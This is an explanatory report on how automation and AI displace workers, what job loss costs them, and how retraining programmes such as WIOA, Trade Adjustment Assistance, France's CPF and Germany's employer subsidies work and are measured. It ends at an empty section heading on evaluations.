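# How retraining, labour mobility and employment protection help workers displaced by automation, and how countries measure them

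## What happens to workers when technology removes their jobs

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people used to do. It raises output per worker and often creates new kinds of work, but it also removes jobs, and the people who held those jobs do not always get the new ones. Economists call it structural change when jobs shift permanently between occupations, industries or regions. In a temporary downturn, by contrast, employers later refill the same posts. Governments try to help displaced workers by paying for retraining, which qualifies adults for a different occupation, by encouraging people to move to other industries or regions, and by regulating dismissal. International organisations publish indicators that compare countries on these policies and, more recently, on how ready they are for artificial intelligence (AI). How much help workers need depends first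 on how much they lose when their jobs disappear.

### From an automated task to a lost job

An occupation consists of several tasks, and a new technology usually takes over only some of them. In *Automation*, a guide for policymakers, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) report that many of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census had disappeared by 2010. Boardinghouse keepers disappeared because demand fell, and telegraph operators because the telegraph became obsolete. Elevator operator was the only occupation that disappeared largely because a machine took over the work. The data end long before current language models, so they are weak evidence of how those models will affect occupations.

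Several things have to happen before automating a task puts anyone out of work. First, a firm has to adopt the technology, and it will not if the cost exceeds the extra profit. In 2013 a panel of machine-learning experts rated accountants and loan officers as fully automatable, and the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne used the panel's judgements in a well-known forecast. Bessen and colleagues point out that people were still doing both jobs seven years later.

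How automation affects employment also depends on demand. Barcode scanners cut checkout times in US grocery stores by 18 to 19%, but the number of cashiers grew. American textile mills automated for more than a century while their workforce expanded, because people owned very few clothes and bought more as cloth became cheaper. By the middle of the twentieth century, most people had plenty of clothes. Productivity kept rising at about the same rate, but sales no longer kept up, and employment in cotton textiles fell from 400,000 in 1940 to under 20,000.

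A firm that needs fewer workers can avoid dismissing anyone by leaving posts empty when staff retire or quit. The people who lose out are then the applicants it would otherwise have hired. If the firm does dismiss people, they bear most of the harm, while colleagues who stay often keep their pay. An occupation can also grow while thousands of its members lose their jobs, because some employers close as others expand. Counts of shrinking occupations are therefore a poor guide to how many workers lose their jobs.

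### Displaced workers and the routes open to them

A displaced worker is someone who loses an established job because the employer closes, shrinks or no longer needs the work, and not because of misconduct. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a similar official definition. Its *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) covers people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because the plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished their position or shift. The bureau focuses on people who had held the job for at least three years. Some programmes help only workers whose whole industry or region is in decline. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, in *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, see no reason to limit the definition this way, since people who lose valuable seniority can expect lower pay whether or not others in their industry or region also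 lose their jobs.

A worker whose tasks disappear may be able to take on new duties with the same employer. Otherwise, they can look for similar work elsewhere, switch to another occupation or industry, move to a place with more vacancies, or retrain before searching. Some people stop working, often by retiring early. None of these routes is easy to take. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, finds that regional employment often recovers in the medium term from shocks such as import competition and digital technology, but many displaced workers remain unemployed for a long time or leave the labour force (OECD, 2026). Few people move from regions with low employment to regions with high employment, and those who do are often the most employable.

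Between January 2023 and December 2025, 3.3 million US workers lost jobs they had held for three years or more, and another 4.1 million lost jobs they had held for less time. By January 2026, 66.1% of the long-tenured group had work again, 18.3% were unemployed and 15.7% had left the labour force. Workers aged 25 to 54 were much more likely to be back at work (72.9%) than those aged 55 to 64 (57.3%). Among people who had gone from one full-time job to another, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from about 62% in the survey two years earlier.

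### How economists measure the loss

The earnings a worker loses with a job are better measured against what the worker would have earned without the job loss, called the counterfactual, than against the worker's old pay. Suppose a worker earned $40,000 in the year before a plant closed and earns $36,000 five years later, which is $4,000 less. Over the same years, pay for similar workers at firms that stayed open rose from $40,000 to $46,000, and this worker would probably have had those raises too. With $46,000 as the estimate of the counterfactual, the loss is $10,000, a quarter of the old salary.

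That answer is right only if the two groups were alike before the job losses. Suppose the plant had stayed open and its managers had dismissed the people whose pay was growing slowest, who would have reached only $42,000 if they had kept their jobs. The dismissal then cost each of them $6,000. The other $4,000 of the gap is selection bias, an error caused by existing differences between the groups. Comparisons of people who take training courses with people who do not have the same problem, since those who enrol may be more determined, or in worse trouble.

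The standard way of dealing with both difficulties owes much to *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992). The study used quarterly earnings records from 1974 to 1986 for 5% of Pennsylvania's wage and salary workers. Its sample included 9,568 people who left their employer between 1980 and 1986 and 14,028 who stayed throughout, all of whom had been with the same firm since at least 1974. To limit selection bias, the study separately analysed workers whose firm had shrunk by more than 30% from its peak in the late 1970s, since a firm that cuts so many jobs is unlikely to be dismissing only poor performers.

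Their model, in simplified notation, is

y_it = α_i + γ_t + βx_it + Σ_k δ_k D^k_it + ε_it

Here y_it is what worker i earned in quarter t. α_i is a fixed level for each worker that accounts for lasting differences in ability, γ_t is the general movement of earnings in that quarter, and x_it contains age and sex. D^k_it equals 1 if the worker lost the job k quarters earlier, with negative values of k for the quarters before the loss, and ε_it is the unexplained remainder. The main estimates are the δ_k, the average gaps between actual and expected earnings k quarters after the separation. A second version of the model also includes an individual growth rate for each worker, so that slow raises are not mistaken for an effect of job loss.

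Jacobson and colleagues found that six years after a mass layoff, workers earned $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss equal to 25% of their former earnings. The gap had hardly narrowed since the third year. Earnings began to fall about three years before workers lost their jobs and were roughly $1,000 below the expected level in the last quarter on the job, partly because struggling firms used more temporary layoffs. The researchers calculated that their estimate of the loss would have been nearly 50% smaller if they had used only one year of earlier earnings. The estimate was even larger when they allowed each worker's earnings to grow at a different rate, which counts against the idea that employers had simply laid off workers whose earnings were growing more slowly.

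The earnings of workers who left firms that were not shrinking so sharply fell by half as much and recovered within three to five years. Long-term losses also varied by region, and were about $700 a quarter larger around Pittsburgh, where unemployment was high, than around Philadelphia. But if the labour market across the whole state had been as strong as Philadelphia's, the average loss would have been only an estimated 30% smaller.

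Two explanations are offered for why losing a job reduces workers' earnings so much for so long. Some of what experienced workers know, such as their employer's processes, products and people, is useful only to that employer. Many companies also fill their better posts from within, so a newcomer of 45 may have to start near the bottom. Both explanations imply that losses rise with tenure, and Jacobson and colleagues found that pattern in records from Washington State. Four years after losing a job, people who had held it for about two years earned 10% less than before, while those who had held it for six years or more earned about 30% less. These figures compare workers' pay with their own earlier pay, so they probably understate the full loss.

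The 25% figure comes from long-serving workers in one state during a severe recession, and their layoffs had many causes besides technology. The sample excludes anyone who went a whole calendar year without wages, which lowers the estimate by leaving out the worst cases. However, the comparison group includes only workers fortunate enough to keep the same job throughout, which raises the estimate.

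### Differences between countries

Research teams tend to define layoffs and choose comparison groups differently, and published estimates for France alone range from 16% to 36%. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss Across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2022) therefore applies a single method to administrative records from seven European countries, mostly from the 1990s to the 2010s. It covers workers aged 50 or under who had spent at least three years at an establishment of 50 people or more, and counts them as displaced if they left in a year when the establishment's employment fell by at least 30%. It compares each displaced worker over five years with a worker who had not lost a job in this way, matched on sex and industry and similar in age, tenure, earlier earnings and employer size.

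The table shows the estimated effects. Earnings include people without work, recorded as zero, while the daily wage covers only people who had a job.

| Country | Earnings after 1 year | Earnings after 5 years | Employment after 5 years | Daily wage after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | −18% | −12% | −4 points | −4% |
| Sweden | −20% | −11% | −4 points | −8% |
| France | −20% | −12% | −6 points | −7% |
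| Austria | −39% | −22% | −9 points | −12% |
| Portugal | −35% | −24% | −17 points | −5% |
| Italy | −40% | −28% | −18 points | −7% |
| Spain | −46% | −33% | −16 points | −17% |

Displaced workers fare worse in southern Europe than in northern Europe, mostly because more of them never return to work. Between 15% and 25% of the Italian, Spanish and Portuguese workers who lost their jobs in 2010 had not found another within five years, and women were more likely than men to leave work permanently. Wage losses do not follow the same north-south pattern. Portuguese workers who find a new job lose less pay than Swedish ones, although far fewer of them find one. Spain's figures cover only the years from 2007, a period that began with a deep slump.

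Bertheau and colleagues then estimated how much of the wage loss came from the change of employer. Some firms pay everyone more than other firms would pay the same people, and a displaced worker who had such an employer often ends up at one that pays less. Moving to a lower-paying firm accounted for about 35% of the wage loss in Spain, between 44% and 68% in Denmark, Italy, Sweden, Austria and France, and nearly all of it in Portugal. A training course can help workers recover that part of the loss only if it leads to a job at a better-paying firm.

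Requiring comparison workers to stay with one employer throughout, as in the Pennsylvania study, could double the estimated losses. An American loss of 25% and a Danish loss of 12% therefore do not measure the same thing, and the ranking within the table is more reliable than any comparison with older studies.

Differences in the workers' age, sex and other recorded characteristics explain little of the ranking. Another possible explanation is active labour market policy, meaning public help in getting work, such as training, job-search assistance and hiring subsidies, rather than benefits alone. The VATT Institute for Economic Research gave this explanation in the headline of its 2022 press release on the study, *Active labour market policies reduce earnings declines following job loss*. The explanation is plausible, but seven countries that differ in many other respects are too few to isolate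 the effect of one policy.

### Workers at firms that automate

The layoffs in these studies had many causes. The most direct evidence on automation itself comes from the Netherlands, where firms report in a yearly business survey how much they spend on outside automation services, including self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, linked the survey to individual records of pay and employment and found that workers lost, on average, a total of 9% of one year's earnings over five years.

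The 2020 draft of *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* follows workers who had been at their firm for at least three years when its automation spending spiked. Some firms spend little on automation in most years and a great deal in an occasional one. The study defines a spike as a year in which a firm's automation spending, as a share of its other costs, was at least three times its usual level. Of the 35,567 firms studied, 10,422 had at least one spike between 2000 and 2016.

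Employment grew about 2% a year faster at automating firms than at other firms, so workers at those other firms would have been a misleading comparison group. The study instead compared workers at automating firms with workers at firms that automated five or more years later. These firms are on a similar path and differ mainly in when they automated.

In the draft, which put the total loss at 10% rather than 9%, the loss grew from about 1% of annual pay in the automation year to 3% four years later. By then, 12.5% of the remaining workers were leaving in a year, compared with 8.8% in the comparison group. Over five years, the average worker spent about 13 more days without a job. Unemployment and other benefits replaced only about 15% of the lost earnings, and some older workers retired early. Daily wages for those in work barely changed. The researchers found no losses after large investments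 in ordinary computers, so spending on technology does not by itself displace workers.

Automation works more slowly than a mass layoff and, as Bessen, Goos and colleagues observe in *Automatic Reaction* (2023), another version of the study, it displaces far fewer workers. But the 9% and the Pennsylvania figure are not evidence that it is gentler on the workers it displaces, because they cover different groups. The 9% is an average over everyone who was at the firm, including the majority who stayed and lost little or nothing, while the Pennsylvania figure covers only people who had lost their jobs. Those who left a Dutch firm because of automation must have lost much more than 9%, and a pay cut among so few people would hardly show in the average daily wage.

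The published Dutch results also show larger than average losses at smaller firms and among older and middle-educated workers. *Automation Worker Dynamics in MNEs and domestic firms*, a later study with a similar design, reports a much larger effect at multinational companies. It estimates that automation led about 24% of long-standing staff to leave by the fourth year, on top of the roughly one third who would have left anyway.

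Which of these patterns AI follows depends on how employers use it. If a company introduces AI tools one team at a time, in a country where permanent staff are costly to dismiss, the effects on workers will probably resemble those at the Dutch firms. If it closes a whole department, the effects will be closer to those of a mass layoff.

### Displacement by AI up to late 2026

Official statistics do not yet show how many people have lost jobs to AI. The number of long-tenured displaced workers in the United States rose by 746,000 between the 2021–23 and 2023–25 survey periods, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics does not list AI or any other technology among the reasons for displacement. In 44.4% of cases, the employer had abolished the position or shift. This category includes both claims clerks whom an insurer replaces with software and workers whose positions it cuts when merging two offices.

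Researchers have had to study AI's effect on employment indirectly, by ranking occupations by AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could perform or speed up, and checking whether employment has changed differently in the more exposed ones. A highly exposed occupation will not necessarily lose jobs, and the available rankings differ. A 2026 review from Brookings, a Washington research institute, sets out the main results. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from the payroll company ADP and found in 2025 that employment of young workers had fallen more in highly exposed occupations, while exposure made little difference for older workers.

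Other researchers see no such effect, or doubt that AI is the cause. Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag (2025) used the government's household survey and found that unemployment had risen less in the more exposed occupations. The survey's sample is too small to single out narrow age groups, and it classes unemployed people by their last job, so people who have never had a job do not appear under any occupation. Their finding is therefore compatible with the earlier one. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet (2026) confirm that job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations, but they date the start of the fall to 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and consider rising interest rates a better explanation. Morgan Frank and colleagues (2026) reached similar results.

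A Brookings review judges the evidence on AI's effect on jobs inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. The mix of occupations in the US economy has been changing at about the same pace as it did after commercial computers and the commercial internet arrived. The review also warns against accepting companies' explanations for layoffs at face value, since a chief executive would rather attribute them to AI than admit to hiring too many people after the pandemic. This caution is sensible, but the findings may soon be out of date, since fewer than one in five American firms were using AI when the review came out.

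So far, the findings point to fewer openings for beginners more than to dismissals of established staff, but how much AI contributes is still disputed. General labour market data show the same weakness but not its cause. The OECD reports that young entrants have increasingly high unemployment compared with the rest of the working-age population. In the United States, the Economic Policy Institute's *Hiring rebounded in August, but long-term unemployment continued to rise* (2026) describes low overall unemployment alongside depressed hiring, with workers staying in their jobs and new entrants struggling to find work. Counts of displaced workers leave out graduates who cannot find a first job, and most policies for displaced workers do not reach them.

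## How public retraining programmes work and how their size is counted

In the United States, a laid-off worker who wants to retrain would probably use services funded by the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), the main federal law that funds training and job-search help. Congress passed it in 2014, and local workforce boards deliver its services through offices called American Job Centers. Governments elsewhere give workers a training account to spend as they choose, subsidise employers who retrain their own staff, or offer every adult a short course. The designs differ most in who decides that a person should retrain and what that person lives on while retraining.

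### One worker's route through WIOA

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Adult and Dislocated Worker Activities Under Title I* (2016) sets out the detailed rules for "dislocated workers", which apply the same way whether software, imports or a merger ended the job. State governors and local boards decide some details, such as when a person counts as unlikely to return to a previous industry or occupation. A clerk whose whole department has closed should qualify easily.

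The US programme for dislocated workers probably reaches fewer than one in ten of the people it is meant for. It served 187,108 people between July 2024 and June 2025, according to the US Department of Labor's *Statewide Performance Report WIOA Adult PY 2024* (2025), while roughly 2.5 million Americans a year were displaced from their jobs between 2023 and 2025. The two counts cover different periods, and some displaced workers use other programmes. Far more people, about 2.6 million in the year to June 2025, used the public Employment Service, which helps with job search but does not pay for courses.

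After the clerk registers, a caseworker decides whether to approve a course. The caseworker must conclude, after an interview or another assessment, that job-search help alone is unlikely to lead to work that supports the clerk or pays about as well as the old job. The caseworker must also find that the clerk needs training to get such work and has the skills and qualifications to complete it. The caseworker records the reasons in the case file. The rules set no minimum period of job search before training, so the caseworker can approve a course at the first meeting if the clerk meets these conditions.

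Most participants do not go on from this stage to retraining. Of the 187,108 dislocated workers, 37,119, or about 20%, received any training. The share was 44% in the parallel WIOA programme for adults in general, which gives priority to people on low incomes. Some of the untrained 80% will have found work quickly or never wanted a course, but the published counts do not separate them from people whom a caseworker turned down.

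If the caseworker agrees, the clerk chooses a course from a state list of approved providers, which shows their prices and past results. The course has to lead to jobs that exist locally or somewhere the clerk is willing to commute or move to. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) gives nursing degrees and classes in data analysis with Microsoft Office and Python as popular examples. The job centre pays the provider through an Individual Training Account, a payment agreement in the clerk's name, so the clerk can't spend the money freely. States and local boards may cap the amount and the length of the course. Someone who wants a more expensive course has to find the difference elsewhere.

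WIOA money is also meant to be used only after other grants, so the centre has to check whether those grants, especially Pell Grants (federal grants for students on low incomes), would cover the cost. If the clerk starts a course while a Pell application is pending and the grant is then awarded, the college must refund the centre for whatever the grant covers.

Even with their fees paid, workers face the harder problem of covering rent and food. Dislocated workers generally train full time, as Hyman and colleagues report, so most cannot earn much while they study. Their main income is unemployment insurance, which varies by state and normally lasts for up to 26 weeks, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. Local boards may add payments for people in need but are not required to. A clerk who begins a two-year nursing course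 on the first day of unemployment would therefore have to cover about eighteen months from savings, loans or a partner's wages. Someone in that position might understandably choose a ten-week certificate or take the next available job.

Of the former participants whose training counted towards the measure, 75.1% obtained a credential. The reported rate of training-related employment was lower, at 37.6%. This figure is somewhat too low because officials count a job as unrelated when nobody has recorded whether it was related. Once a participant has a job, follow-up help must remain available for at least 12 months if the board considers it appropriate.

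### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Until 2022, workers who lost jobs to foreign competition could get much more help from Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which began in its present form in 1974. It offered training that could last more than two years, and weekly payments for up to 130 weeks if they spent much of that time in full-time training. The clerk in the example would have qualified if the insurer had moved the work abroad, at least after Congress extended the programme to services in 2009, but not if software alone had replaced the claims department.

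Workers could enter Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) only if someone filed a group petition on behalf of the workers at their firm and the Labor Department certified that trade was an important cause of the layoffs. The state then obtained a list of names from the employer and wrote to invite those workers to an office, where staff checked each person's eligibility. D'Amico and Schochet (2012), in *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*, followed people who lost jobs in about 2005 and 2006 through these steps. Only about half of those eligible took up any substantial benefit. More than 90% of these participants received the weekly payments, but only about half had training paid for by TAA. Although the programme was designed largely for retraining, only roughly a quarter of eligible workers retrained under it.

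Under the US Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) programme, waivers let many workers take weekly payments without training. From 2002, workers had to enrol in a course within 8 weeks of their group's certification or 16 weeks of their own layoff, whichever was later, or lose the payments. Some officials thought that this rushed people into choosing badly, and states issued so many waivers that the deadline had little effect on when workers started training. If workers aged 50 and over took a lower-paid job, TAA could instead make up half of the difference in pay for two years, to a maximum of $10,000. Very few used this option at first, partly because they had to find the job within 26 weeks and give up their right to training.

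Those who did train were little more likely than WIOA's trainees to enter the field they had studied. Among people who had taken occupational courses and were working in the fourth year after losing their jobs, 37% were in the occupation they had trained for. The share was higher for courses in health care, production and transport. It was also higher for trainees who had received a career assessment before choosing a course, although D'Amico and Schochet do not treat this as proof that the assessment caused the difference.

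TAA has been closing since 1 July 2022, when its legal authority lapsed, and the Labor Department can no longer accept or decide petitions. The US Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2024) reports 995 undecided petitions covering 150,058 workers in December 2024. Certified workers who still had their jobs on the closing date lost their entitlement, including about 1,925 Electrolux employees in Tennessee.

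Workers whom the US Department of Labor certified and whose employers laid them off before the deadline keep their training rights for life. Its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* gives the example of 1,200 people who lost their jobs when a US Steel plant closed in 2016 and can still ask for a course. States must therefore maintain the programme even in years when nobody uses it. The programme's appropriation fell from $466 million in 2023 to $29 million in 2024, and the 2027 request is also about $29 million.

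Several proposals, none of them law when published, would change these arrangements. The US House of Representatives' *TAA Modernization Act* (2026) would reopen TAA based on the rules of June 2021. The US Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefit. It would also create "transition wages" for people who retrain, to address the gap in income that WIOA leaves. In April 2026 a House committee voted 19 to 14 to approve a bill to renew WIOA, as Ravnitzky-Silberglied (2026) reported for the association of local workforce boards in *A Stronger Workforce for America Act of 2026 Approved by House Committee*. The association objects that the bill provides too little money for the changes AI may bring, though its members would receive some of that money. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*,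 reports that a new nonprofit, RAISE US, has more than $500 million in private money to spend on training with states and large employers.

### Accounts, employer subsidies and short courses

France gives workers a personal training account, the *compte personnel de formation* (CPF), to spend on courses they choose. A full-time worker receives €500 a year, up to a ceiling of €5,000. For people with few qualifications, the credit is €800 a year and the ceiling is €8,000. Holders book courses through a government website or app and need their employer's consent only to attend during working hours. In May 2024 the government introduced a fixed charge, initially €100, for most users who have a job, but not for jobseekers.

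Singapore's version, SkillsFuture Credit, began with S$500 for every citizen aged 25 and over. In 2024 the government added S$4,000 for those aged 40 and over, which they can spend on a narrower range of courses with closer links to employment. In 2025 it began paying an allowance to people in this age group who study full time. The allowance is half their previous average income, up to S$3,000 a month, for at most 24 months.

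Workers with a training account can choose a course without a caseworker's approval, but they also lose the caseworker's advice. Accounts suit people who already know which qualification to get. Our clerk may not know, and could spend ten years of French credits on a course that local employers do not value. The sums are also too small to live on. Singapore pays an allowance because mid-career workers need an income as well as help with fees, which makes its scheme more like TAA than like the French account.

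Germany supports training while people still have a job. Under a reform of April 2024, the Federal Employment Agency covers the full cost of an approved course at firms with fewer than 50 employees, half at firms with 50 to 499 and a quarter at larger ones. It also refunds the employer part of the employee's wage for the hours spent studying. The course must last more than 120 hours and teach skills beyond those the present job requires in the short term. Where structural change threatens a large part of a firm's workforce, a second benefit replaces 60% of the net pay that employees lose while training, or 67% if they have children, and the employer pays for the course.

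Under the German subsidy, workers keep an income while they train and will probably have a job afterwards, which solves two of the problems that unemployed trainees face in the United States. But the subsidy only helps workers whose employer wants to keep them. An insurer could use it to retrain claims clerks as fraud investigators. If the insurer has no other work for the clerks, they must register as unemployed and ask the employment agency for a training voucher, which a caseworker decides whether to grant.

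The British government is aiming for much larger numbers. Asked in Parliament what it was doing about jobs lost to AI, it said that it hopes to improve the AI skills of 10 million workers by 2030 and that every adult can take free training through a scheme called AI Skills Boost (UK Parliament, *Employment*, 2026). It has also set up a £200 million fund to help businesses acquire AI skills and adopt the technology (Computer Weekly, *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption*, 2026).

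Learning to use AI in one's present job is different from retraining for a new occupation. A clerk who learns to check claims with a chatbot may become more productive, and perhaps more likely to keep the job in the next round of cuts, but the course is of little help once the department has closed. Ten million people could complete such a course without any of them changing occupation, so the British target does not measure how many displaced workers the country can retrain. The German subsidy and WIOA can each pay for both kinds of learning. WIOA allows boards to spend some of their money on people who are still employed.

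### Spending and participation figures

To compare countries, the OECD adds up public spending on labour market programmes and divides it by GDP. It counts active measures, such as training, separately from unemployment benefits. In 2019, before the pandemic distorted the figures, active measures cost nearly 2% of GDP in Denmark, about 0.6% in Germany and about 0.1% in the United States. Spending on training alone is smaller. The US Department of Labor has asked Congress for $3.4 billion in 2027 for a single grant to states for training and related services, which is about 0.01% of a GDP of more than $30 trillion.

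Such figures measure government spending, but incompletely. When a Pell Grant pays for the clerk's nursing course, the money is counted as student aid under education, although the clerk is as much a displaced worker as someone whose fees WIOA pays. The rule that other grants must be used before WIOA funds therefore makes American retraining look smaller than it is. Countries that train displaced adults in ordinary colleges have the same problem.

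Differences in unemployment also make spending hard to compare across countries. A country that spends 0.6% of GDP on active measures with 10% of its labour force out of work spends much less on each unemployed person than an otherwise similar country that spends 0.4% with 4% out of work. Spending can also rise in a recession because more people qualify, or collapse because a law has expired, as happened with TAA.

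Surveys of adult learning count participants instead of spending, and the result depends heavily on the period they cover. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, publishes figures from two such surveys. In 2022, one found that about 12% of EU adults aged 25 to 64 had taken part in education or training in the previous four weeks. The other found that about 40% had done so in the previous twelve months, or 47% with guided on-the-job training included.

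The choice of period can reverse the order of countries. On the four-week question, Spain had about 15% and Germany about 8%. Over twelve months, excluding guided on-the-job training, Germany had about 54% and Spain about 34%.

Differences in course length can reverse the ranking of two countries when a survey covers the last four weeks instead of the last twelve months. Suppose that 48% of adults in one country each take a single one-day course, spread evenly over the year, and nobody studies for longer. The twelve-month figure is 48%, but the four-week figure is a little under 4%, because it includes only people whose course fell in the last 28 days. In another country, 4% of adults are on year-long courses and nobody else studies, so both figures are 4%. The two countries look almost the same on the four-week measure, although only the second gives anyone enough instruction to change occupation.

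Neither question is much use alone for judging how well a country retrains displaced workers. The answers to both include fire-safety days, language classes and training that employers require of staff who are in no danger of losing their jobs. A count of displaced adults who complete a substantial course for a new occupation would be more informative, but it is hard to produce even from administrative records. Hyman and colleagues had data on more than 1.6 million periods of training under WIOA and its predecessor, the Workforce Investment Act (WIA). Only 22% had complete occupation codes, because local boards decide whether to report them.

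### Reported results and actual effects

The US Department of Labor's *WIOA Titles I and III National Performance Summary* lists six results that WIOA programmes must report. The first three are the share of former participants in work in the second quarter after leaving the programme, the share in work in the fourth quarter, and median earnings in the second quarter. The other three are the share who obtain a credential, the share who make measurable progress while still on a course, and, under a definition that took effect in 2024, the share who stay with the same employer. People who only used a centre's computers or picked up information do not count as participants.

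In the latest report, the dislocated worker programme had employment rates of 69.0% in the second quarter and 70.5% in the fourth, and median quarterly earnings of $9,897. These figures cover all participants, only about a fifth of whom received training, so they mostly show what happened to people who had help with their job search.

Even if everyone had trained, the job-finding rate would have a more basic limitation, because it includes people who would have found work anyway. A programme's effect is only the difference between that rate and the rate its participants would have had without it. The table compares two imaginary programmes.

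| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in work | 80% | 55% |
| Comparable non-participants in work | 78% | 40% |
| Effect | 2 points | 15 points |
| Extra people in work per 1,000 participants | 20 | 150 |
| Cost per extra person in work, at $5,000 a place | $250,000 | about $33,000 |

Programme A might teach spreadsheets to recently laid-off graduates in a booming city, and programme B might train former factory workers in a town with few vacancies. A would meet a 70% job-placement target and B would miss it. A government that moved money from B to A would improve its published results but leave more people out of work.

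Age alone can shift the real figures by a similar amount. Among dislocated workers, 72.8% of those aged 25 to 44 were employed in the second quarter after leaving WIOA, compared with 50.2% of those aged 60 and over. A centre with equal numbers from both groups and typical results for each would report 61.5%. If it stopped serving the older group, its rate would rise by 11 percentage points without helping any more people into work.

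Comparing one programme's rate with another's does not solve the problem, because different people use each programme. The Employment Service, which mostly offers job-search help, reported 66.8%, about two points below the dislocated worker programme. This gap does not show that the more expensive programme adds two points.

Caseworkers decide who enters training, which complicates even careful comparisons between trainees and other jobseekers. Hyman and colleagues match each trainee with a similar person who received only job-search help, and argue that caseworkers' control over entry makes the division between the groups partly random. This may be true to some extent, since two caseworkers can judge the same applicant differently. But the rules require caseworkers to choose people who have poor prospects without training and who seem able to complete it. Choosing people with poor prospects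 would make training look less effective than it is, while choosing those who seem able to finish would make it look more effective. The rules alone don't show which effect is stronger.

### Targets and easy cases

Staff who must meet a job-finding target have a reason to prefer applicants who would find jobs without their help. D'Amico and Schochet encountered this concern during visits to American job centres between 2004 and 2011. The Labor Department wanted participants in Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) to enrol in Workforce Investment Act (WIA) programmes as well, because TAA could not generally pay for its own caseworkers at the time. Many participants were still not enrolled in both, partly because staff feared that TAA clients would lower WIA's results and add to caseloads. These clients were older and less educated than other jobseekers, and had often spent many years in one job.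 Those who did enrol in both programmes generally received more thorough advice and assessment.

This is evidence of what officials feared, but it does not show how many people they turned away. The Job Training Partnership Act governed federal training in the 1980s and 1990s and rewarded agencies for good results. Research on how agencies responded is mixed. Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke found that agencies timed the closing of participants' files to improve their own scores, and that this made the training less effective. But James Heckman, Jeffrey Smith and Christopher Taber studied admissions at a centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, and found that caseworkers tended to favour the applicants with the worst job prospects, despite the targets. Staff clearly respond to how their superiors measure them, but many also took the job to help people in difficulty.

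To weaken the incentive, WIOA adjusts targets using a statistical model of participants' characteristics and local economic conditions. A centre with many clients over 60 should then have a lower target than one with few. The model can use only what the records contain, such as age, education and time out of work. It therefore misses differences that a caseworker can see, such as which of two 58-year-old clerks with the same qualifications is more confident.

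TAA missed its targets for employment and course completion in 2025. 73.9% of former participants were employed in the second quarter after leaving, against a target of 76.1%, and 76.1% of trainees completed their courses, against a target of 80%. The US Department of Labor suggests that this was because the programme was now reaching people who had been out of work for years before they began training. That is plausible, since nobody laid off after June 2022 could join. But TAA could also have missed its targets because the programme had become worse, and it is impossible to tell which explanation is right without a comparison group.

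## What evaluations of retraining find

The measured effect of a course depends on when researchers compare trainees with similar people who did not train, because retraining usually lowers earnings before it raises them. People on a full-time course search less for work and turn down jobs that would interrupt their studies, while similar people outside the course are finding work. Economists call the resulting fall in employment and earnings the lock-in effect. Jacobson and colleagues estimated that displaced workers under 35 who attended community college in Washington State roughly full time earned 60% less than similar workers who were not studying, and that older ones earned 75% less. The true effect is probably smaller, since some people enrol because their job search is already going badly.

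When the course ends, trainees start looking for work, but the comparison group has a head start. If employers value what the trainees have learned, the trainees catch up over the next year or two and then begin to earn more than the comparison group. This advantage, the return to training, may last until retirement, or it may fade as the new skill goes out of date or as workers who never took the course learn the same things on the job.

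### Weighing early losses against later gains

The net gain from a course is the sum of these yearly differences in earnings, minus what the course cost:

G = Σ_t (A_t − B_t) / (1 + r)^t − C

A_t is what the trainee earns in year t after starting the course, and B_t is what the same person would have earned without it. The sum runs over the years the evaluation covers. The discount rate r makes money received later count for less, and C is the cost of teaching. C excludes earnings lost during the course because the sum already includes them as negative differences.

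The table applies the formula to two invented courses. Each costs $5,000, and the discount rate is 3%. Trainees lose $8,000 in earnings in the first year. They are $2,000 ahead in the second year and $5,000 ahead in the third. After that, trainees from one course keep their advantage, while those from the other gradually lose it.

| Year | Lasting course: earnings difference | Net gain so far | Fading course: earnings difference | Net gain so far |
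|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$8,000 | −$12,800 | −$8,000 | −$12,800 |
| 2 | +$2,000 | −$10,900 | +$2,000 | −$10,900 |
| 3 | +$5,000 | −$6,300 | +$5,000 | −$6,300 |
| 4 | +$5,000 | −$1,900 | +$2,500 | −$4,100 |
| 5 | +$5,000 | +$2,400 | 0 | −$4,100 |
| 6 | +$5,000 | +$6,600 | 0 | −$4,100 |

An evaluation of the lasting course would show a loss of $10,900 per trainee after two years but a profit of $6,600 after six. Three years of data would not be enough to tell the two courses apart.

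Older workers gain less from the same increase in earnings because they have fewer working years left. Jacobson and colleagues give the example of a $10,000 course that raises earnings by $2,000 a year until retirement. At a discount rate of 2%, a 30-year-old with 35 working years left gains about $40,000 after costs, and a 50-year-old with 15 years left gains $15,700. For the older worker to gain as much as the younger one, the course would have to raise earnings by $3,900 a year.

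They also calculate how much training would undo a typical loss. Ordinary schooling returns about 7% a year after inflation. At that rate, a worker whose pay has fallen from $30,000 to $25,000 needs an investment of just over $70,000 to recover the difference, such as 20 months of study with $30,000 in teaching costs and $40,000 in lost earnings. Most public programmes spend roughly a tenth as much. A $3,000 course that raises pay by 2% or 3% may be good value, but it leaves most of the loss in place.

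### More than 200 evaluations compared

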